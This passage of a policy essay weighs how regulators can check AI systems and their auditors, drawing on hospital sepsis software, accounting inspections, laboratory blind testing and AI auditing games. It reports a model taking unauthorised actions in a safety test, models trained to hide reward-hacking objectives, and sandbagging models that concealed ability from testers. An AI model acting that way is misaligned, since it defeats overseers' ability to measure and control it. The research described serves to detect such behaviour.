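The pilot's weakest point is its handling of software changes. In its proposal, Doctronic says it will feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and update its safety settings, yet the phases count patients since the pilot began, not since the last update. In its published answers on the pilots, the state doesn't say that a new model has to repeat any phase. TechTarget cites the Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello, who warns that vendors may be able to make significant changes after adoption with less scrutiny than the original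 tool received.

A monthly sample might take a long time to catch a bad update. Suppose Nolla issues 200 prescriptions a month, physicians check 20 of them, and an update makes 2% of all prescriptions wrong. The physicians would have a one-in-three chance of seeing an error in the first month, and about a 70% chance within three months. Utah could borrow from the FDA's change control plans and require the AI to repeat an agreed set of test cases after every update, then return to full review if the results get worse.

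### Access to models with fewer safeguards

Some AI developers decide which customers to trust before seeing what those customers do. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is generally available. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos.

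OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. At launch, individuals could verify their identity online and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only tier. OpenAI's rules still banned members from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without permission, and automated monitors still checked for suspicious activity.

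These programmes exempt customers from a safeguard rather than from external review, but the reasoning is similar. The developer presumes from a customer's identity or profession that the customer will use a dangerous ability well.

The case for granting access by credential is strong. A security engineer who wants to fix a flaw may first need to show that an attacker could exploit it, and the engineer's request can look exactly like an attacker's. A safeguard that checks only the request must block both or allow both, but credentials can help the developer tell them apart. Blocking everyone would also mostly hurt defenders, because criminals can use other models or steal access.

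An applicant's identity is the easiest thing for a developer to check, and knowing it gives the developer somebody to ban or report. Purpose is harder to check, because a firm that tests its clients' networks and one that attacks other people's may describe their work in similar words. A developer can ask how an applicant protects its accounts, but a written policy doesn't show that staff follow it. None of these checks measures whether the applicant can keep a powerful agent under control.

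Honest experts can make mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute would pass any reasonable check of identity, purpose or expertise, yet Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on live systems during one of the institute's tests.

Trusted customers can also lose control of their access, as METR did when attackers stole a key to public AI models. The danger grows with the number of customers. If each of 500 approved organisations has a 1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one will is more than 99%. Developers should therefore plan for attackers to get hold of some trusted accounts.

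Controls on use are therefore at least as important as the application. A developer could ask a customer to prove that it controls a network before letting the model attack it, limit what any one account can do in a day, and look for sudden changes in how an account is used. Some of these measures have drawbacks. A security firm may not want an AI company to read its work on unfixed flaws, and a volunteer who maintains widely used software may lack the paperwork of a large firm. But these controls would limit the damage from customers who make mistakes or are compromised, which a better application form would not.

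### The Epic sepsis model

Clinical experience doesn't necessarily make hospitals good at judging software. Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, supplied a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it, although there was little independent evidence of how well it worked.

Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would get 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but they found 63%.

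The model did even worse as an alarm. At the tested threshold, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to investigate about eight alerts to find one case. Staff could eventually learn that most alerts were false, but they would have no alert to question when the model missed a patient. The FDA gave a similar reason for not relying on radiologists to spot software errors.

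Epic objected that the study had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That may explain some of the poor results at one threshold, but the 63% figure doesn't depend on which threshold a hospital chooses. In making this objection, Epic also conceded that a hospital could not rely on Epic's figures without doing its own work.

In 2022 Epic revised the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. A later Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the original model did no better than chance when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had recognised the illness. Some of its apparent accuracy had come from data showing that doctors were already treating the patient. A hospital that checks only overall accuracy could miss this problem, so the design of a local test matters as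 well as whether one takes place.

Many hospitals that use predictive models do not test them on their own data. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from their records vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them on their own data for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to have done these evaluations. In federal figures for 2024, about four in five hospitals with models reported some evaluation for accuracy, but that can mean anything from a brief check to a careful study.

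Resources predict whether a hospital tests its software, but they are a poor basis for an exemption because a regulator can ask to see the test itself. The hospitals least able to run a test have the most to lose from a misleading vendor figure, so excusing them because of the burden would leave their patients with the least protection.

A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and Michigan's rate of sepsis would see about 130 cases, easily enough to tell 63% from 76%. The main obstacle is probably a shortage of people who can extract the data and design the comparison. A regional centre could do that work for many small hospitals, using each hospital's own records, and repeat it when the vendor changes the model.

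## Auditors: whether credentials and experience show that they can audit

If a regional centre tested software for small hospitals, somebody would have to decide whether its tests were any good. The usual evidence is the same as for developers: years in the field, professional qualifications and a well-known name. If this evidence is too weak to exempt a developer from review, regulators should be wary of accepting it from evaluators.

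AI auditing is too new for long-term data on who does it well. But psychologists have spent decades studying what predicts performance in other jobs, and the US audit regulator reports how often accounting firms' audits fall short.

### Years of experience and job performance

Studies of hiring usually report a correlation between some fact about a candidate and how well that person later does the job. A correlation of 0 means the fact is useless for prediction, and 1 means it ranks everyone perfectly. If two workers are picked at random, the one with the higher score or longer experience is better at the job half the time at a correlation of 0, and about 63% of the time at 0.4.

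*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reworked the main summaries of this research. The correlations below come from the same team's follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The last column converts them into odds, assuming that scores and performance follow a bell curve.

| Evidence about the candidate | Correlation with job performance | How often the bet wins |
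|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same job-related questions for everyone) | 0.42 | 64% |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample (doing a piece of the job) | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

Years of experience predict job performance barely better than chance. The other methods are far from perfect, but combinations of them do better than any one alone. The correlations also vary a lot between workplaces. In about a tenth of settings, the correlation for structured interviews would be below 0.18, though 0.18 is still well above the average for experience.

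*A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) covered 44 samples with 11,785 workers. The correlation between experience gained before joining an employer and job performance was 0.06. It was only slightly higher, at 0.07, for experience in similar tasks, jobs or occupations. Experience predicted performance somewhat better when people first started a job, though few studies had tested this.

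Credentials vary more than experience does in how much they show about someone's ability. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and Krivacek, in *Making the grade*, found correlations in the 0.30s and 0.40s between job performance and grades in courses closely related to the work, including practical classes where teachers assess students on tasks they will later do in the job. So a certificate that someone earned by auditing a real system under examination might be quite informative, but one for attending a two-day course probably isn't.

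### What happens to doctors

Medicine is a closer comparison with auditing, since doctors are highly trained, work with incomplete evidence and usually need a licence. In *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 evaluations of how doctors' performance varied with their age or years in practice. In 32, older or more experienced doctors did worse on every outcome. In another 13, they did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest. In only two did they do better on any outcome without a later decline.

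All 12 studies of medical knowledge found that older or longer-serving doctors knew less. The evidence on patients' health was weaker. The strongest study covered 39,007 people with heart attacks and found that mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated. The standard error was 0.27%, so the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Later research is more favorable to experienced doctors. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers studies published after the earlier review's search ended. Of its 63 evaluations, 27 found at least a partly positive relationship, 22 found none and 14 found at least a partly negative one. The clearest benefit was in safety, particularly in surgery. Both reviews mostly counted results instead of combining them into an average effect, so neither gives a good estimate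 of the size of the differences. Together, they don't support a general rule that doctors get better or worse with time.

Even ten years of auditing AI systems could easily teach someone very little. Surgeons repeat similar operations and often find out within days if something went wrong. Facts about treatments, however, go out of date, and a doctor who misses the change may never notice. AI auditing looks more like keeping up with treatments than like surgery, because the systems change every few months and an auditor who overlooks a hidden flaw may never hear about it.

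### Credentials as a minimum standard

The main objection to this evidence is that the studies compare people who already have the job. Employers had already turned away many of the applicants who knew nothing, and every doctor in the reviews had been through medical school. A licence might be very useful for keeping out incompetent people even if years in practice don't separate good doctors from mediocre ones.

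The reply is right about licences, but years of experience probably predict performance poorly even after correcting for selection. If employers had hired only the more experienced half of their applicants, and the published correlation of 0.07 hadn't been corrected for this, the correlation among all applicants would be about 0.12. If they had hired only the most experienced tenth, it would be about 0.17. Both figures are still much lower than the 0.40 for a test of job knowledge.

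Sackett and colleagues also found that researchers had often made this kind of correction too large. About 80% of the studies tested current employees, whom employers had usually chosen by some other method, so the missing applicants made less difference than the standard adjustment assumed. This is a large part of why estimates fell for several hiring methods, including work samples, which an influential 1998 summary had put at 0.54.

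These calculations assume that each extra year of experience matters about equally. If auditors learn a great deal in their first year and almost nothing in their tenth, a correlation among established auditors would miss most of the benefit of some experience. It is therefore still sensible to require AI auditors to have done at least a few audits under supervision. Meeting that minimum is a reason to let someone start work, but since everyone in the profession has met it, it can't show which auditors need no further checking.

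### How often accounting firms fall short

American accounting firms used to rely heavily on each other to check their audit work. Under a programme run by their profession, one firm reviewed another's audit practice every three years. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the time Andersen's client Enron collapsed in late 2001. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that answers to the SEC and has its own inspectors.

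The PCAOB's inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits. Every year they inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients, and they inspect other firms at least once every three years. The board must publish a report on each inspection. The most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the auditor signed an opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it.

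The latest figures cover parts of 780 audits at 143 firms (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

| Firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in the US | 20% | 8% |
| All six large US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
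| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

Professional accountants led all these audits, so the profession's credentials can't explain why some firms fail much more often than others. A licence helps exclude people with no training, but failure rates among these firms still ranged from 8% to 58%.

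Size and reputation are better predictors of audit quality. An investor who knew only that a Big Four firm had done an audit would be right to expect fewer deficiencies. But the other two firms in the group of six are also large, old and well known. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports deficiencies in 10 of 29 audits at BDO (34%) and 9 of 27 at Grant Thornton (33%). These rates are about the same as for small US firms outside the networks. The samples are small, so either firm's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to about 54%.

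Deficiency rates also change much faster than a firm's experience does. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025, and BDO's fell from 86% to 60% to 34% over the same years. If a regulator had exempted EY from inspection in 2023 because of its long history, it would have exempted a firm with deficiencies in more than a third of its inspected audits. It also wouldn't have known when the firm improved.

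The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky. This weakens comparisons between firms, because the percentages don't describe all of a firm's work and one firm's riskiest clients may be harder to audit than another's. The percentages are still much better evidence about auditing than a firm's age, because they come from inspections of its audits.

### A deficient audit can still reach the right answer

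If an auditor approved a company's accounts without checking whether half its stock existed, inspectors would call that a deficiency even if all the stock was in the warehouse. PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte that most such findings don't necessarily mean the accounts are materially wrong.

The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the audit profession's own industry body, says that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The figure of 312 matches the total for the six largest firms, which had 39 deficient audits between them, so at most one of those 39 had led to a restatement.

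This is less reassuring than it first seems, because a company restates its accounts only if somebody finds the error, and a poor audit makes that less likely. The deficiency rate measures careless work and the restatement rate measures errors that came to light, so neither measures how many errors auditors miss. Inspectors can't easily find that out unless they already know what is wrong with the accounts, which is one reason to test auditors on cases with known answers.

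This problem is worse in AI auditing, because a company with false accounts eventually runs out of cash, while a model with a dangerous tendency may show no sign of it for years.

### Doubts about the inspectors

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) questions the fall in the Big Four's rate from 20% to 8%. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been about 17%, and the article puts the odds that chance explains the drop at 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and staff and replaced all but one of its board members. Accounting firms can ask the board to change a draft report through a confidential process, so outsiders can't tell whether the inspectors originally found more problems.

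EY's explanation, by contrast, is that it spent $1 billion on technology and staff. Jha reports that the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October that it was still working to identify the causes.

The table also shows that the rate for other US firms with more than 100 clients fell even further, from 52% to 18%, which would be surprising if the board had gone easy only on the biggest and most influential firms. General leniency would explain that drop better, but it would probably also have lowered the rate for foreign firms in global networks, which rose slightly. The overall rate was also falling before the board changed. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) shows a drop from 46% in 2023. Some of the improvement is probably real, but it is hard to say how much without an outside team repeating a sample of the inspections.

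The measure may also become less informative. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on each firm's system of quality control. In November 2026 the SEC approved changes to the rule that requires firms to have such a system. There is a reasonable case for shifting inspectors' time this way, since a good system should prevent many deficiencies at once. But the FDA tried something similar in Pre-Cert and concluded that looking at an organisation couldn't replace looking at its products. Inspectors can discover from the audit files that a system which seems well designed isn't working.

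This matters beyond accounting because several proposals for AI auditing use the PCAOB as their model. Even if a supervisor of auditors has the power to inspect them, it can lose the independence or staff it needs to use that power well.

### New York City's independence test

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

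Under the city's rules, an independent auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement, can't have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The rules set no test of competence, so an auditor doesn't need a licence, accreditation or minimum experience, and doesn't have to pass an exam.

One defence of this is that the required calculation is simple. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Anyone who can use a spreadsheet can do this, and the law sets no pass mark for the auditor to apply.

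Judging whether the data can support the calculation is harder. The vendor may supply records that combine several employers, leave out applicants who didn't state their race, or cover a job quite unlike the one the employer is filling. Suppose a tool selects 12 of 40 applicants in one group and 160 of 400 in another. The ratio is again 0.75, but with only 40 people in the smaller group, a gap of this size could easily be chance. A competent auditor would point this out, but an incompetent one who met the same independence test could report the ratio without that warning and mislead readers of the summary.

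Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, and rejected applicants will seldom know enough about an employer's software to complain.

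The Comptroller's result shows the value of having a second team repeat the first team's work. Until the Comptroller did so, nearly everyone appeared to be complying, based on the department's figure. The result doesn't show how many bias audits were wrong, because the Comptroller was checking whether the city had made employers follow the law.

### Proposals for qualifying AI auditors

Later rules address competence, but only loosely. Illinois accepts experience in hiring or contracting with the right specialists as a sign of competence, and the European Code leaves the developer to judge whether an evaluator is adequately qualified. Standards bodies, researchers, legislators and campaigners have made more detailed proposals.

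ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, covers organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, the policies and procedures a company uses to govern its use or development of AI. The certifier must show that its auditors have the relevant knowledge, that it controls conflicts of interest and that it allows enough time for each audit, so the standard deals mainly with credentials and processes. A national accreditation body can then assess the certifier, partly by watching its auditors at work, and accreditation bodies evaluate one another under international agreements.

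Watching an audit is a better way to judge an auditor than reading their CV. But the observer usually doesn't know what there was to find, so they can see only whether the auditor followed a sensible method. Accreditation under the standard covers the auditing of management systems, so it is poor evidence that a certifier can test whether a model will help someone build a weapon.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier developers, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialisms. They would combine it with a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say over this body's standards, and it could punish bad auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published studies of how good the audits are.

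Accreditation would presumably begin with credentials and processes, while the oversight body and the studies could examine performance. The tiers make sense because audits vary so much in difficulty. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that can rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to reach the highest level. An auditor who is good enough for the first level may be unable to audit at the third.

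If AI companies pay for the studies that rate their auditors, they may prefer to fund researchers who rate lenient auditors favorably. Routing the money through a body that the companies don't control would reduce this risk.

The draft Great American AI Act would create federally licensed verification organisations, which would at least make the federal government responsible for deciding who may verify. How much a licence shows about an organisation's ability depends on what the organisation must do to get it and what could cause it to be revoked. If applicants only have to list their staff's qualifications, the licence is just another credential.

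### Government examiners first

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says there is no healthy market of independent verifiers today, so federal staff should examine developers directly from the outset. The proposal would cover companies that train models with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

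Private verifiers would come in only after an official had certified, against fixed criteria, that enough qualified ones existed. The change would happen separately for each of five areas of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control:

1. The government does all the examinations.
2. The government and an accredited verifier chosen by the developer both examine the developer.
3. Two accredited verifiers examine it, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government.

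Verifiers would check only whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The government would always decide whether the framework is good enough, a question the Illinois audit does not cover.

Accreditation would again start with credentials and capacity, but this plan puts more weight on performance than the other plans do. The regulator would inspect verifiers' work, and a large difference between two examinations would prompt a review. Suppose a developer fails to follow its framework in ten serious ways. The verifier it chose misses half of these failures, and the one the government assigned misses a fifth. If their misses are unrelated, the assigned verifier will on average find four failures that the chosen one missed, and the chosen verifier will find one that the assigned one missed. Over several examinations, the regulator could see which verifier was weaker without knowing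 beforehand what the failures were.

On average, both verifiers would miss one of the ten failures, or more if they used the same methods. The regulator would also need to be sure that the second team had worked independently, because copying the first report would be the easiest way to reach the same findings.

Under the plan, developers' fees would also pass through a fund that the regulator runs, no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers would have to rotate. These rules address verifiers' incentives, which a test of skill cannot do.

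To check the government's own work, ARI would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, review each part of the regime before it expires after nine years. That is a long time to leave a weak regulator uncorrected, although the plan also includes some earlier reviews. A more useful safeguard is that federal staff would always carry out a share of the examinations in every area. Regulators who still do some of the work themselves depend less on other people's descriptions of it than the FAA did on Boeing's, and are more likely to notice when someone else has done it badly.

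| Scheme | What the auditor must show | Check on the auditor's work | Who reviews the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Independence | None required | Nobody routinely |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Knowledge, impartiality and sound procedures | Accreditors watch some audits | National accreditation bodies |
| Brundage and colleagues | Accreditation by tier and specialism | Oversight body and published studies | Non-profit body with government-approved standards |
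| ARI | Accreditation for each area of risk | Inspections and comparison with a second examiner | Federal regulator |

### Keeping small groups and journalists in the field

Any of these schemes could reduce the already small number of auditors. If a regulator required ten years' experience of auditing frontier models, nobody would qualify. Even a three-year requirement would favour people who had worked at the leading developers, many of whom own shares in those companies. In American data collected by Sackett and colleagues, the average gap between White and Black people is about half a standard deviation for years of experience and less than a quarter for structured interviews. Requiring experience would therefore exclude more Black candidates than using structured interviews, and it would predict job performance much less well.

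Independence rules can have a similar effect. If no verifier could get more than 20% of its revenue from one developer, a large accounting firm with thousands of other clients would easily meet the limit. A specialist non-profit with no other income would need contracts with at least five developers, and ARI expects the market to contain only a handful of them. ARI does say that the limit should depend on the size of the market. It would also accredit verifiers for one area of risk at a time, so a small team of biologists wouldn't need to employ cybersecurity experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small specialists could work as subcontractors or form consortia.

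External review would take many people. With six developers and five areas of risk, the last phase of ARI's plan would require 60 examinations in each cycle, though the government would do some of them. The European Code exempts developers that can't find a qualified evaluator, so raising the required qualifications could even reduce the amount of review.

Journalists and public-interest groups can do much of their work without the company's permission. In 2016 ProPublica reporters studied a risk score used in a Florida county's criminal courts and found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. The score's developer disputed the method, and researchers later showed that some reasonable definitions of fairness can't all be met at once. ProPublica had published its data, so critics could check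 the analysis. The reporters would have struggled to meet an accreditation requirement for auditors, and the public would have been worse off without their work.

The solution is probably to restrict particular roles and leave testing in general open to everyone. Anyone who signs a legally required audit, or handles a model's weights and a company's secrets, should have to show competence and good security, but testing a product already on sale should not require a licence. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith safety research, but only if it follows established best practices. If a government wrote those practices with large audit firms in mind, a reporter or a volunteer group could lose the protection over a paperwork failure that endangered nobody.

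For the restricted roles, a regulator could admit newcomers provisionally, pair each with an established auditor and compare their findings. This costs more than checking a CV, and some newcomers would do the job badly. But the comparison might also show that the established auditor is the weaker of the two, which a regulator relying on CVs would be unlikely to discover.

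## Testing auditors and evaluators on problems with known answers

Comparing two auditors' findings on the same system can show a regulator what one of them missed, but not what both missed. A known-answer test can reveal this, because the organiser already knows the correct result of the case it gives the auditor. The test is a kind of work sample, which predicts job performance much better than years of experience do. US medical laboratories have had to take known-answer tests since the 1990s, and researchers have recently built similar ones for people and software that audit AI models.

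### How regulators test medical laboratories

A laboratory that gets a blood type wrong can kill a patient, and the doctor who receives the result usually can't spot the mistake. US rules therefore require laboratories that do anything beyond the simplest tests to analyse samples from an approved outside programme. The requirement applied to about 36,000 laboratories as of January 2020, according to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022).

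The Code of Federal Regulations' *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty* requires at least three rounds of bacteriology testing a year, with at least five samples in each. The programme must vary the samples over time and include important emerging bacteria. A companion part of the code, *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*, sets the pass mark at 80% for most tests and at 100% for blood typing and for checking that donated blood is compatible with a patient. A laboratory that skips a round without an accepted excuse scores zero.

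A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, faces sanctions. The first time this happens, the regulator may order training or technical help instead, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory hasn't shown that it is fixing the problem, or it has a poor compliance history. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a suspension lasts at least six months, and the laboratory must pass two consecutive rounds before the regulator will consider reinstating it. A laboratory's record can affect how the regulator responds to a failure, but even a laboratory with a good record must take the next test.

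Five samples are too few to reveal much in one round, so the scheme works mainly because testing is repeated. If each sample has a single right answer, a laboratory that gets 30% of samples wrong in the long run would still pass a round 53% of the time. But it would have a 46% chance of facing sanctions within a year and a 76% chance within two, compared with about 2% in a year for a laboratory that gets 10% wrong.

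Regulators also test some people individually. Everyone who reads Pap smears, which screen for cervical cancer, must score at least 90% on a ten-slide test each year. Anyone who fails twice gets extra training, and colleagues must re-examine that person's slides until he or she passes a 20-slide test. After a third failure, the person must complete 35 hours of education and pass another test before reading any more slides.

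### Laboratories take more care with samples they recognise

Most of these tests have a weakness: the laboratory knows which samples are tests. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing*, measured how much this matters by disguising samples with known lead levels as blood from ordinary patients and sending them to up to 42 certified laboratories. The same laboratories also received the material openly as test samples. They got unacceptable results for 17.7% of the disguised samples and 4.5% of the open ones.

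In the first phase, 7 of 22 laboratories passed the open test but scored below 80% on the disguised samples. Parsons and colleagues considered most of the differences between the two results too small to matter clinically, although two of the seven laboratories had errors serious enough to need further investigation. The open test therefore had some value, but it made laboratories look about four times as reliable as they were.

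A laboratory can easily get a better score without doing better routine work. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that a laboratory may measure a test sample several times and report the average, although it measures a normal sample only once. Averaging four measurements would halve the random error. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, tells laboratories to measure test samples as many times as patients' samples, but such a rule is hard to enforce when staff can tell the two apart.

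Drug testing has shown the same pattern. *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing (1988)* compared the results of 50 commercial laboratories on open and blind samples. The laboratories missed more drugs in the blind samples. The researchers also found blind testing difficult to carry out.

### Blind tests in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, has made blind testing routine. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division invents cases and slips them into the normal workload. The division makes up suspects, registers volunteers' fingerprints under false names, and submits requests in the names of consenting police officers. By 2018 it aimed for about 5% of each section's cases to be tests.

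Analysts completed 901 test cases between September 2015 and the end of 2018, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 of them as tests. The clues included submission forms with handwriting too neat for a police officer and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold one. Analysts get a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a test and pay $1 for mistaking a real case for a test. The quality division uses their reasons for suspecting a test to make later ones more convincing.

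The tests also exposed problems outside the analysis. In one drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, so the center added another check. The organisers also made mistakes, once contaminating a cocaine sample with methamphetamine. The analyst correctly reported both drugs, though the answer key listed only cocaine.

Supplies cost little in most laboratory sections, but Hundl and colleagues think a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff. It also needs cooperation from the police. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* says a laboratory must first have case managers who stand between analysts and the people requesting tests. CSAFE (2025), a research centre for forensic statistics, reports that Houston put 376 prints into 144 blind fingerprint cases over two years.

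The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because examiners could pass without making a correct identification. An examiner who developed no fingerprints from an object still passed by using the right techniques in the right order. In a later series of 51 firearms cases, examiners made no outright errors, but they answered "inconclusive" on about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. That may have been right where the evidence was poor, but if a test never penalises inconclusive answers, examiners can also do well by avoiding difficult decisions.

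### Searching AI models for planted flaws

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) describe a similar test for AI auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model seeks high scores in training instead of doing what its developer wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

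This is the hidden-objective experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, and the unsuccessful team was the one that could only query the model. Because only one team had such limited access, the experiment can't show how much of the failure came from poor access and how much from the team. A result like this applies to an auditor with a particular level of access, so a firm that passes with full access has not shown that it could audit the same model through a public interface.

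Human teams also can't play the same game twice, since they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, published in July 2025, reports on AI agents that can start afresh each time. An investigator agent with tools for inspecting the model and its training data solved Marks and colleagues' hidden-objective game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early ideas, and the success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. A separate agent found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models, though a person had to review many transcripts to recognise them. Anthropic had used the hidden-objective game while developing the investigator, so its scores there may be too high.

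AuditBench is a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are obvious, while others appear only in particular situations, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI agent 16 attempts to identify each model's behaviour with each set of tools. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts.

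These scores are probably out of date, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that many newer ones surpass. The scoring was also generous, since the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. In bacteriology, by contrast, a laboratory that correctly names the one organism in a sample but adds a wrong one scores 50%. Under that rule, one correct guess and nine wrong ones would score 10%.

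### When auditors accuse safe models

Every model in AuditBench had a planted flaw, and the agent knew it was looking for one. An auditor in a real investigation doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so a good test should also include models without a planted flaw.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. One group of researchers prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid some of their ability during tests. A team of three or four testers then tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three models that were not sandbagging, and they declared only one model fit for release, which was sandbagging.

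The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and ended with two of the five right, slightly below the two and a half that coin tosses would average. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. However, it also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, and the testers ran out of time to try it on every task. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and a handful of models can't provide a reliable error rate.

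False alarms matter more when dangerous models are rare. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If one model in 20 is dangerous, about two-thirds of the auditor's warnings will be false. Developers would then have a good excuse for ignoring them. A regulator who counted only the planted flaws the auditor caught would miss this problem.

### How many planted flaws are enough

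If an auditor misses a share *m* of all flaws, the chance of finding all *n* independent planted flaws is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate still plausible after a perfect score, at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

| Planted flaws | Highest plausible miss rate if the auditor finds all of them | If the auditor misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
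| 14 | 19% | 30% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

An auditor who finds all 30 planted flaws might still miss one in ten. The auditor would need to find 300 out of 300 to lower that figure to about one in a hundred.

Requiring a perfect score to pass would be unwise. An auditor who misses only 5% of flaws would miss at least one flaw in a test containing 30 about 79% of the time. Regulators would do better to publish the estimated miss rate with its margin of error, then use it to decide how much checking the auditor needs.

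The flaws also have to be independent. AuditBench's 56 models contain only 14 different behaviours, so an auditor who can't recognise one of them may fail on all four models that have it. Sixteen attempts at the same model show how consistent an agent is, but they test it on only one flaw.

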